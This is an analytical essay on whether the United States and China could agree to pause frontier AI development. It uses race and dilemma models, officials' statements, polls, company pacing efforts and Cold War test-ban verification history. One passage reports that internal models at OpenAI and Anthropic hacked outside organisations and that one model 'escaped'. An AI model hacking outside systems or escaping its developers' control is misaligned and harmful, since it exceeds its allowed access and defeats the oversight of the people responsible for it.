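A government that intends to race and one that fears being cheated can both say publicly that they will not stop alone, that their rival is untrustworthy and that humans must stay in control of AI. They differ in what they would do if offered a pause.

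| What the government prefers | Would call for human control | Would accept a pause if both sides could detect cheating in time | Would keep a pause that it could secretly break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mutual race to a mutual pause (Deadlock) | Yes | No | No |
| A sole advance to a mutual pause, and a mutual pause to a mutual race (prisoner's dilemma) | Yes | Yes | No |
| A mutual pause to every other outcome (trust dilemma) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it trusted its rival enough |

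Suppose an American analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China would keep a joint pause. She thinks a Chinese government that would keep the pause is 95% likely to call for human control, and one that would break it is 90% likely to make the same call. Hearing such a call should raise her estimate only to 51%.

She can learn much more from an action that a government planning to cheat would have reason to avoid. Suppose Beijing let American inspectors into its largest data centres before any treaty required it. If she thought this 60% likely from a government that would keep a pause and 10% likely from one that would break it, her estimate that Beijing would keep a pause should rise to 86%. In Abraham and colleagues' example, when c is 2, a state needs to be at least 80% confident in its rival before it pauses. The inspections would raise her estimate above that threshold, while the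 speech would barely change it.

Neither government has made a gesture of this kind, but their statements and policies contain some clues about how they rank the outcomes, especially where an official gives a reason that fits one ranking better than another.

### Washington's position

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In Shenzhen, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, VOA reported.

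Trump has said that new guardrails could endanger American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is a good reason not to stop alone or sign a pause that China could break. It is a weaker objection to a pause that both sides kept, because the United States would enter it with the better models.

Trump's other reason is that AI is "almost completely good" and that rules could destroy its potential. If this view prevails in the White House, US preferences are closer to Deadlock than to a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States may reject even a perfectly verified pause. But Trump also said that AI has "some bad elements" and that "we have to be careful", so it is unclear how he would rank the outcomes.

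On 20 November Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Ten days earlier he had told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Neither of these goals for the dialogue requires the countries to slow AI development.

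Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve such talks. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead pauses even if its rival races, provided it fears a catastrophe enough. Washington has not paused, which suggests that it doesn't fear losing control enough or is less sure of its lead than it claims. It could also believe that it would lose much more ground by halting than the model assumes.

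### What the chip rules signal

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, AsiaOne reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

Such rules could serve a government that wants to win a race or, as Amodei proposes, one that wants a longer lead so that it can slow down safely. The rules alone do not show which Washington intends, though Trump's opposition to regulation makes the second less likely. The difference may not matter much to Chinese officials, because either way the United States is trying to hold their country back while asking it to discuss shared dangers. They had already turned the Geneva talks to export controls two years earlier.

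Washington still lets China buy some advanced chips. Bessent said that China could buy Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip, under licence. If Washington expected the contest for superintelligence to be decided within a year or two, it would have little strategic reason to allow such sales, though it might allow them for commercial reasons.

China has ordered few of these chips while it builds its own chip industry, which Bessent thought was "probably many years behind". If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence was close and would decide the balance of power, they would have strong reason to buy every chip they could. Their restraint suggests that they expect a longer contest, or that they don't see themselves as racing to superintelligence at all. The low orders are stronger evidence than Bessent's estimate, since he has an interest in describing Chinese chips as far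 behind.

### American opinion

Roussel and colleagues cite American opinion polls to argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising and that this makes a pause more plausible. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until they can show it is safe and controllable. About 60% supported the institute's proposed six-month pause. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same year, 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity.

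Roussel and colleagues do not give the sample sizes or the full questions, and the 64% figure comes from an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition. They say the Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the figure, but that poll took place more than two years earlier, and the result they quote is about risk. A person could think that AI threatens humanity and still want the United States to reach superintelligence before China.

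These figures show that many Americans are worried, but they don't show whether more are worried than before, because that would require asking the same question at least twice. They also don't show what respondents would want if China refused to stop, which is the case that advocates of racing care about most.

The expert surveys have a similar gap. Roussel and colleagues cite the survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers and earlier surveys in which experts put the chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31%, but they do not separate Chinese researchers from American ones, and they cite no poll of the Chinese public. An American official therefore can't learn from this evidence whether people in China share the fear that would make a joint pause work.

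They also point to government action, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the new AI safety institutes. But this all happened while Biden was president, and Sullivan's account suggests that Trump at first cared much less about the subject. The alarm over Mythos in 2026 is better evidence that fear can change policy under Trump, though it led to talks, not a slowdown.

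Congress could push the administration further after the midterm elections, in which Trump's party suffered losses. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, shared his essay and wrote that Congress's top priority must be to rein in frontier laboratories, pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence.

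The American ranking of outcomes may therefore change with the people in power. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this by listing election cycles among the things their model leaves out. Such a change could make a pause possible, but the prospect of it could also make an American promise less convincing. Chinese officials have already seen one administration begin talks on AI and the next show little interest in continuing them.

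### Beijing's position

Xi's call to keep AI under human control comes closer to expressing a fear of losing control than anything his delegation said in Geneva. At the White House in September, he said that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "develop and manage AI for good". Chinese leaders may have become more worried since 2024, or they may have decided that such language makes China look responsible without requiring it to do anything. Both explanations fit the change equally well.

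Other Chinese officials put more weight on development and access. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He described the talks as a way to help AI develop for everyone's benefit, and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing it. His published remarks did not mention slowing down.

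Foreign Minister Wang Yi called on 13 November for more dialogue and cooperation on AI and opposed turning technology into a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Three days later, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about an AI declaration the United States had signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that nobody should form closed, exclusive circles, Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported.

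These positions suit a country that is behind. More cooperation would give China better access to American methods and chips, and a larger role for the United Nations would limit Washington's ability to set rules with its allies. But a Chinese government that wanted a pause could take the same positions, because it would not want to join one on American terms.

Holding the AI dialogue within the two countries' trade consultations may encourage bargaining over these interests, because officials can discuss AI alongside tariffs and export controls. That could help if the United States ever wanted to offer China a share of AI's benefits in return for restraint. But a trade dispute could also interrupt talks about safety.

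### Whether China wants superintelligence

Some China specialists think the dilemma rests on a mistake about what Beijing wants. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that the United States is focused on AGI, while China is focused on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of its economy. On this view, China sees several races and does not consider the race to superintelligence the most important.

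Sullivan broadly agrees. He said Chinese officials are less convinced than Americans that AGI will transform everything, so they found American warnings about losing control abstract. The newspaper also reported that the Chinese state has directed computing power towards specific applications instead of the broad effort needed to approach AGI. Most insiders it spoke to believe this guidance to companies shows Beijing's true intentions.

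Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said that China had not fallen behind on purpose. Leaders of China's top AI laboratories openly complain that they lack computing power, and some have said that they may never catch their American competitors. Many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which suggests that they do want to reach the frontier.

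Roussel and colleagues also mention Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. His plan shows that at least one large Chinese company wants superintelligence. The government may not share this goal, but a government strongly opposed to it would probably not let a leading company advertise it.

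A White House memo accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing them. Distillation is weak evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, because a country that mainly wanted useful AI for its factories would also want cheap copies of the best models.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because a country that cannot reach the frontier and one that doesn't want to would both put their money into applications. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that leading Chinese companies have much less money than their American rivals. OpenAI was then worth nearly $800 billion, and leading listed Chinese AI companies about $20 billion. If shortages of money and chips explain China's strategy, it could change if they eased. The small number of H200 orders counts against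 this explanation, because it suggests China is partly choosing to do without American chips.

Even if China is not racing now, it might start if the United States stopped. A Chinese laboratory that believes it can never catch up with OpenAI has little reason to spend everything on trying, but it would have more if OpenAI paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. China's present behaviour is therefore only a rough guide to how it would behave during an American pause.

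The diffusion view still weakens one argument for racing, Bessent's claim that China won't pause. That claim is much less certain if Chinese leaders place little value on superintelligence. In Abraham and colleagues' example, American officials who put the danger, c, at 2 would need 80% confidence to pause, and evidence about Chinese priorities could help them reach it.

But if they put c at 1, they would accelerate even if certain that China had no interest in AGI. The obstacle to a pause would then be American ambition, and learning more about China would not remove it.

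### Whether talk of a race creates one

Sheehan said that American experts are so sure of AGI's importance that they "can't believe China isn't focused on this, as well". Some suspect that China's interest in applications conceals an AGI programme in the mountains. They are inferring China's goals partly from their own, and Chinese denials do little to change their minds.

Past negotiations make such denials even less convincing. The Los Angeles Times describes a pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions. Washington now believes that agreements on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity put American companies at a disadvantage. Even if China truthfully said that it was behind and had no plans for superintelligence, American negotiators might still suspect it of seeking another deal that was bad for the United States.

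In a trust dilemma, this suspicion can be enough to start a race. Suppose both governments put c at 2. If each is 85% confident that the other would join a pause, both pause. If speeches about winning the race lower that confidence to 75%, both accelerate, even though neither government's goals have changed. Each can then cite the other's acceleration as proof that it was right to worry. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race that the United States had to win.

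In a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, a state accelerates even if it fully trusts its rival, so friendlier rhetoric would not prevent a race. People who blame the race on rhetoric therefore have to show that both governments would prefer to pause if they trusted each other. Trump's remarks make it doubtful that the current American administration would.

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta are also competing with one another to reach AGI first, and would do so even if officials never mentioned China. McGuire adds that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which gives both countries a reason to compete even if neither misunderstands the other.

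Still, talk of a race may determine whether governments try to restrain that competition. An American official who believes that China will never stop has no reason to ask Beijing what it would accept, so the belief goes untested. In the Caixin essay, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. A shared rule would fall far short of a pause, but it could delay companies and cost them money, and a government that enforced it would give its rival better evidence of its intentions than another promise to keep AI under human control.

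## Whether firms and other states would undo a pause between two

A pause agreed by Washington and Beijing would bind their companies only if each government enforced it, and it would not bind developers in other countries. Forlini (2026) writes in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that, according to game theory, a coordinated effort is doomed if one party doesn't comply. That is true of only some many-player dilemmas.

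### The smallest group that gains from restraint

In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), the economist Thomas Schelling extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but is also better off the more of the others hold back. Schelling used k for the smallest number of players who would gain by holding back together even if everyone else defected. The outsiders do better still, and the members may resent them, but the members are better off than if everyone had defected.

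Suppose the world has ten equal AI programmes: three in the United States, three in China and one in each of four other states. Racing raises a programme's own payoff by 3.5, but the danger it creates lowers every programme's payoff by 1, including its own.

| Who pauses | Programmes still racing | Payoff per paused programme | Payoff per racing programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | – | −6.5 |
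| United States | 7 | −7 | −3.5 |
| United States and China | 4 | −4 | −0.5 |
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | – |

Here k is 4, because three programmes that paused together would get −7 each, which is worse than the −6.5 from a general race, while four would get −6. Neither the United States nor China has enough programmes to gain by pausing alone. If both pause, they gain 2.5 per programme, even though four other states keep racing.

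Each would still be tempted to cheat, because resuming alone would raise its payoff from −4 to −3.5. The smaller states have a stronger incentive to race. If one of them joined the pause, its payoff would fall from −0.5 to −3, since most of the danger from its programme falls on others.

Adding members can also make the remaining outsiders harder to recruit. In the example, the four outsiders would each get 0 instead of −0.5 if they all joined. But if only one joins, the other three get 0.5 each by racing, so they would be worse off joining, even together. Schelling noted that members could threaten to disband unless the outsiders joined, though the outsiders would have to believe the threat.

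The example assumes that each programme adds its own share of the danger. If a single racing programme were enough to reduce everyone's payoff by 10, the paused states would get −10 until the last outsider stopped. Then k would be all ten, and Forlini would be right. Schelling gives the example of whaling, where whalers who hold back cannot benefit, however many they are, if enough others hunt without limit. A pause could also increase the number of outsiders by drawing money and engineers into new programmes abroad.

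Whether the United States and China form a viable group depends on how dangerous a small programme is and how easily new programmes can start. Compute and talent are concentrated in the two countries, which suggests that they do form one, at least for dangers that only very large training runs create.

### Why more competitors take more risks

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman explained in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) how competition leads developers to trade safety for speed. Much of the later work on AI races builds on their model, which appeared in a journal in 2016.

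Each of n teams has a skill between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When µ is high, skill affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

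Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n),

up to the maximum of 1. More teams or greater enmity therefore mean less safety. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give the following chances of disaster when µ is 2.

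| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams use it to decide how much risk to take. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind does the same to stay ahead.

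There are exceptions. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking risks. When skill matters a lot (µ = 6) and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%. Full information can also be safer than partial information when enmity is low and skill matters little. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, the chance of disaster is 72% if each team knows only its own skill and 35% if each also knows the other's.

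*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides some evidence that people respond to their position in a race and to what their opponent does. But these findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not registered in advance. The experiment focused on risks to the player who took them, so it provides little evidence about dangers that everyone shares.

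### When it helps to know what a rival is doing

Fudenberg and Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, firms find it harder to keep pacing together when they can hide their newest AI models for longer.

The two results differ because players can respond to the information in different ways. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close can only affect the level they choose. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a firm that sees its rival start racing can race too, which discourages the rival from starting. Information about rivals can therefore intensify a race when there is no agreement, but it can also help enforce an agreement.

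This is a reason to introduce transparency together with an agreement. Inspectors could also report whether a state was complying without revealing how good its models were, although testing a model for compliance may also show how good it is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make the trust an agreement needs harder to build.

### Companies within each state

The companies inside each country face their own many-player dilemma. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories competing to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. When the laboratories race, they take 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When one rule binds them all to the pace that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is about 4%.

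At racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A laboratory that cared only about arriving late and its own share of the danger would accept that delay if it lowered the hazard by just 0.0075. Gan attributes the difference to the fear of losing the commercial prize. That conclusion depends partly on the assumed strength of the contest, which Gan set so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research.

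If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only partway. Extra safety work also achieves less than a limit on speed. When every laboratory must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety controls and audits but sets no speed limit, so in Gan's model it would not slow the race.

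In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies warned in the letter *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But it did not ask for a pause, and its signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. He signed because he preferred planning to a panicked response in a crisis.

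OpenAI and Anthropic also paused training on new models and had largely restarted by September, after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside organisations. Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had stopped training the model that escaped.

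These pauses show that a company can stop briefly when its own systems alarm it. A company that expects another break-in to bring lawsuits and lost customers may gain by stopping, regardless of what its rivals do. Under a mutual pause, a company would also have to stay stopped after fixing its own problems, on the understanding that its rivals would too. OpenAI and Anthropic resumed once they had improved their own safeguards. Both spoke in favour of coordinated pacing, but neither adopted a formal pause.

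Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in September that companies don't need to coordinate. He said that liability and competition already give each laboratory enough reason to train its models safely, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent to improve security without first asking others to do the same. (Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief AI scientist, had signed the July letter.)

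The Muse delay supports Zuckerberg's claim that companies will fix problems that threaten their own business. It is weaker evidence that they would act to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can lose no more than it is worth, however much harm it does to others. Liability also cannot deter a company that expects a disaster to leave nobody able to sue.

Meta could undo a voluntary agreement among American companies, but Washington could force it to comply with a treaty. Companies may need the government's permission to cooperate, since an agreement to slow down could break competition law. Thomas reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking exemptions from that law.

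The US government has shown that it can restrain American AI companies. The Center for American Progress reports that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Those measures limited who could use finished models. Stopping a company from training new models would cost the company more and be harder to check.

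### Other states and open-weight models

Developers in other countries could start from existing open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such a model and train it further, and governments could not recall the copies under a later agreement. Chinese companies have made open-weight models central to their country's AI strategy, and the United States has exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework for frontier releases.

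Publishing research openly can also weaken the motive to race. In Gan's model of companies, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. But real companies publish late and keep some research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals.

Bessent estimates the American lead at three to six months. This is also a rough guide to how far downloadable models trail the frontier, since the leading American laboratories keep their weights private. But Chinese developers would be inside a pause, so that gap would only be the starting point for outsiders. How fast they caught up would depend on their own compute and how much they could copy.

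The table shows estimates of how long outsiders would take to close a six-month gap, which is the gap the leader could open in six months at its speed when the pause began. The estimates use Gan's assumptions about research speed and compute growth, except where outsiders get no more chips. Copying closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month. The calculation ignores any help that better models give to research.

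| Conditions for outsiders | Months to catch up with 1% of the leader's research compute | Months to catch up with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Can copy and get more chips | 15 | 9 |
| Can copy but get no more chips | 19 | 10 |
| Cannot copy but get more chips | 26 | 13 |
| Can do neither | 60 | 19 |

With a three-month gap, outsiders with 1% of the leader's compute would need 11 months to catch up in the first case and 30 in the last. A pause of about a year could therefore end before they caught up. They would catch up during Plan A's five-year halt unless the gap was at least six months and the two powers cut off both chips and copying.

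Copying would be difficult to stop, because companies could keep serving customers during a pause and outsiders could train their own models on the answers. The agreement would also have to cover the release of model weights, because outsiders who downloaded a model at the frozen frontier would catch up the same day.

Outsiders that caught up would not immediately pull ahead, because they would have nothing left to copy. The two powers would also still have far more compute if they chose to resume. Chip supply would matter most from then on. Outsiders that began with 1% of the leader's compute and got no more chips would need another five years to advance as far as the leader did in six months. If they could not copy but their compute had kept doubling, they would need only about ten months.

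The United States and China could not control the supply of the most advanced chips alone, since Taiwan makes most of them and a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them. Bringing in these suppliers would mean satisfying more governments. But a group that controls the chips can hold back outsiders who refuse to join, which Schelling's smallest viable group cannot do.

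## What earlier arms races show about verification and restraint

Abraham and colleagues note that plans for controlling AI often borrow from Cold War treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those treaties differed in how strongly each side was tempted to cheat, how well it could observe its rival, how quickly cheating could bring an advantage, and how well the agreement worked. The attempt to ban nuclear tests is the closest parallel to an AI pause, because the negotiators could not agree on how to detect secret tests.

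### The nuclear test ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began formal talks on ending nuclear tests in October 1958. The leaders of all three apparently favoured a ban on every kind of test, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty) by Richards and Zavales (1996). If so, they were closer to a trust dilemma than to a prisoner's dilemma. Some of their advisers did not share this preference. The physicist Edward Teller, who promoted new American weapons, opposed even the partial ban that the three countries eventually signed.

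Nuclear tests in the air or under water were easy to detect from far away. A deep underground explosion traps its radioactive debris in the rock, so outsiders can detect it only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. When scientists from both sides met in Geneva in July 1958, they had data from just one fully contained underground test, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons.

The scientists recommended a worldwide network of 160 to 170 monitoring posts on land, plus ten ships. They expected it to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the rest. Soviet scientists estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, while American scientists estimated 100.

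Within months, new American tests made the problem look worse. US officials said the network could reliably identify only events of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like 5-kiloton explosions. At RAND, Albert Latter calculated that setting off a bomb in a large cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300. Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it.

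The negotiators then argued for years about how many suspicious events on Soviet territory inspectors could investigate on site. The table combines figures from Richards and Zavales and from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*.

| Date | American demand (inspections a year) | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 to March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

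Moscow withdrew its offer to allow inspections in November 1961, saying that the West wanted them only to send in spies. Khrushchev renewed the offer in a letter to Kennedy in December 1962, according to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency. According to the Congressional Record for 1973, the two sides' final positions were seven inspections and three, and they had not settled other questions about inspections.

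The gap may have mattered less than it seemed. In 1960 American officials thought that inspecting 30% of unidentified events would be enough to deter cheating. By 1962 they expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union of magnitude 4.75 or more, which they equated with about 20 kilotons. Three inspections would have covered 20% to 30% of those events, and seven would have covered 47% to 70%. By the 1960 standard, the Soviet offer was nearly enough for large tests. But the United States now also wanted to ban smaller tests, which would have added many more events to check.

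Richards and Zavales think a comprehensive ban would also have had too little support in Congress to be ratified, even if the two governments had agreed on a number.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 shook both governments and gave them their first real impetus for nuclear arms control, according to AFSA's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*. Washington then more than halved its original demand for inspections and Moscow renewed its offer, but a gap remained between them. Fear of losing control of AI may likewise not be enough to produce a pause.

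In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not provide for inspections, because each side assumed its own instruments would detect violations.

### How the powers behaved while testing was restricted

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain informally stopped nuclear testing in late 1958. Each ran many tests in the two months before the agreed start date. An AI pause with a published start date could set off a similar rush to finish training runs.

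The Soviet Union ended the moratorium on nuclear testing in September 1961 with its largest series of tests so far, which it had clearly been preparing during the pause. American laboratories had not been allowed to buy cable, because that might have looked like a plan to resume testing. Two weeks after the Soviet tests began, the laboratories managed only a small underground explosion. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium.

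Better seismometers would not have revealed those preparations. During an AI pause, a state could likewise install chips and plan its next training run without starting it. A rival that avoided such preparations to show good faith would take longer to respond if that state resumed training.

After 1963 the powers moved their tests underground. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, or about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, argues that it helped the two superpowers keep developing weapons by making underground tests routine.

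Some underground tests leaked radioactive gas across borders, which may have broken the treaty. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that both superpowers escaped public criticism for these possible breaches. This fits the National Institute for Public Policy's (2026) complaint that Washington tends to overlook violations to protect the arms control process. But the United States also had a selfish reason to keep quiet, because its own tests had leaked.

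Seismologists later found that the experts of 1959 had been far too pessimistic. Underground explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes of similar strength, so seismologists can tell the two apart. By the early 1970s, the number of ambiguous earthquakes, which Romney had put at 100 to 500 a year, had fallen to about zero. The United States had paid for much of this progress. Before 1960 it spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. A government panel then persuaded it to spend about $18 million a year on improvements.

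People who say that nobody can verify an AI pause may be making the same mistake, especially since engineers have so far tested only small pilot verification systems. But the seismologists were looking for a fixed target. A 5-kiloton explosion always releases the same energy, so better instruments made it easier to detect. AI inspectors would also need their methods to keep up with falling compute requirements, because a training run that reaches a given level of capability needs less compute each year and becomes easier to hide.

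### Ships, missiles and germs

Other agreements covered weapons that were easier or harder to see than underground tests.

| Agreement | What a cheat would gain | What outsiders could see | Time a cheat needed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | A larger fleet than its rivals | Large ships under construction | Years | Restraint until the mid-1930s |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Better weapon designs | Tests above ground | A single test could help | Tests moved underground |
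| SALT I, 1972 | More missile launchers | Silos and submarines, by satellite | Years | Launcher limits held, but warheads multiplied |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | A weapon its rival had given up | Very little | Short, in ordinary-looking laboratories | A large secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Hidden mobile missiles | Little without inspectors | Shorter than for silos | Both sides destroyed the banned missiles |

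The naval treaty needed no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that British, American and French officials thought nobody could build a battleship in secret. Spies might miss a little extra tonnage, but that would hardly affect the balance of power. Restraint ended after political changes in Germany and Japan led them to abandon the treaties, even though their ships could be counted.

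The same powers failed to limit military aircraft. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so counting a country's existing bombers gave little indication of how many it could build in a war. AI is more like those aircraft than like battleships, because the chips that run AI services for customers can also train a forbidden model.

Satellites made the first limits on long-range nuclear missiles possible. In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their missile and bomber forces, with inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union refused, and some American officials privately disliked the inspections too. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which limited silos and submarine launchers because satellites could count them.

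Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. However, a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, whereas by 1972 it had largely caught up in missile launchers. China is behind in AI now, so it may have the same objection to a freeze, even if inspectors could verify it perfectly.

Satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads per missile, and both sides fitted missiles with several warheads each. The START treaty of 1991 later allowed inspectors to check the warheads on selected missiles. In 2021 the two sides extended its successor, New START, by five years, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, and it expired in February 2026. A limit on AI chips would have the same weakness as a limit on launchers, because developers could run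 better algorithms on the chips they were allowed to keep.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest evidence for sceptics of an unverified pause. It banned biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, so it evidently preferred to stop whether or not the Soviet Union did. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

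Discovery of the programme did not lead to inspections. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas write in their history of the programme that the United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, mainly to protect its own research on defences against biological weapons.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman's theory tries to explain that reluctance. If two states fear only that the other will cheat in secret, each can reassure the other by giving inspectors unrestricted access. Yet states rarely do this, even though arms races are expensive.

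In their model, one state can arm secretly and the other can monitor it. If the monitoring state catches its rival, it can attack or build up its own forces. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, an agreement can deter secret arming when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects one that has not yet succeeded. S is the two states' total saving from avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if its rival caught and punished it, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose, because it forfeits the rewards of the agreement whether it is caught or reveals its new weapon.

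Faster secret programmes need much closer monitoring. Suppose S is 5, G is 20 and k is 0.5. If a secret programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the other state must detect at least 22% of unfinished programmes per period. If the chance is 20%, it must detect at least 62.5%.

Closer monitoring can also make the host less secure. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may learn where legal ones are, how well the host guards them or how to overthrow its government. In the example, the two states have a total gain of 5 to divide. If the inspectors' findings made an attack worth 6 more to their government, no division of that gain would satisfy both sides. The host would expect this and keep the inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, and they conclude that an agreement needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating but not enough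 to invite an attack.

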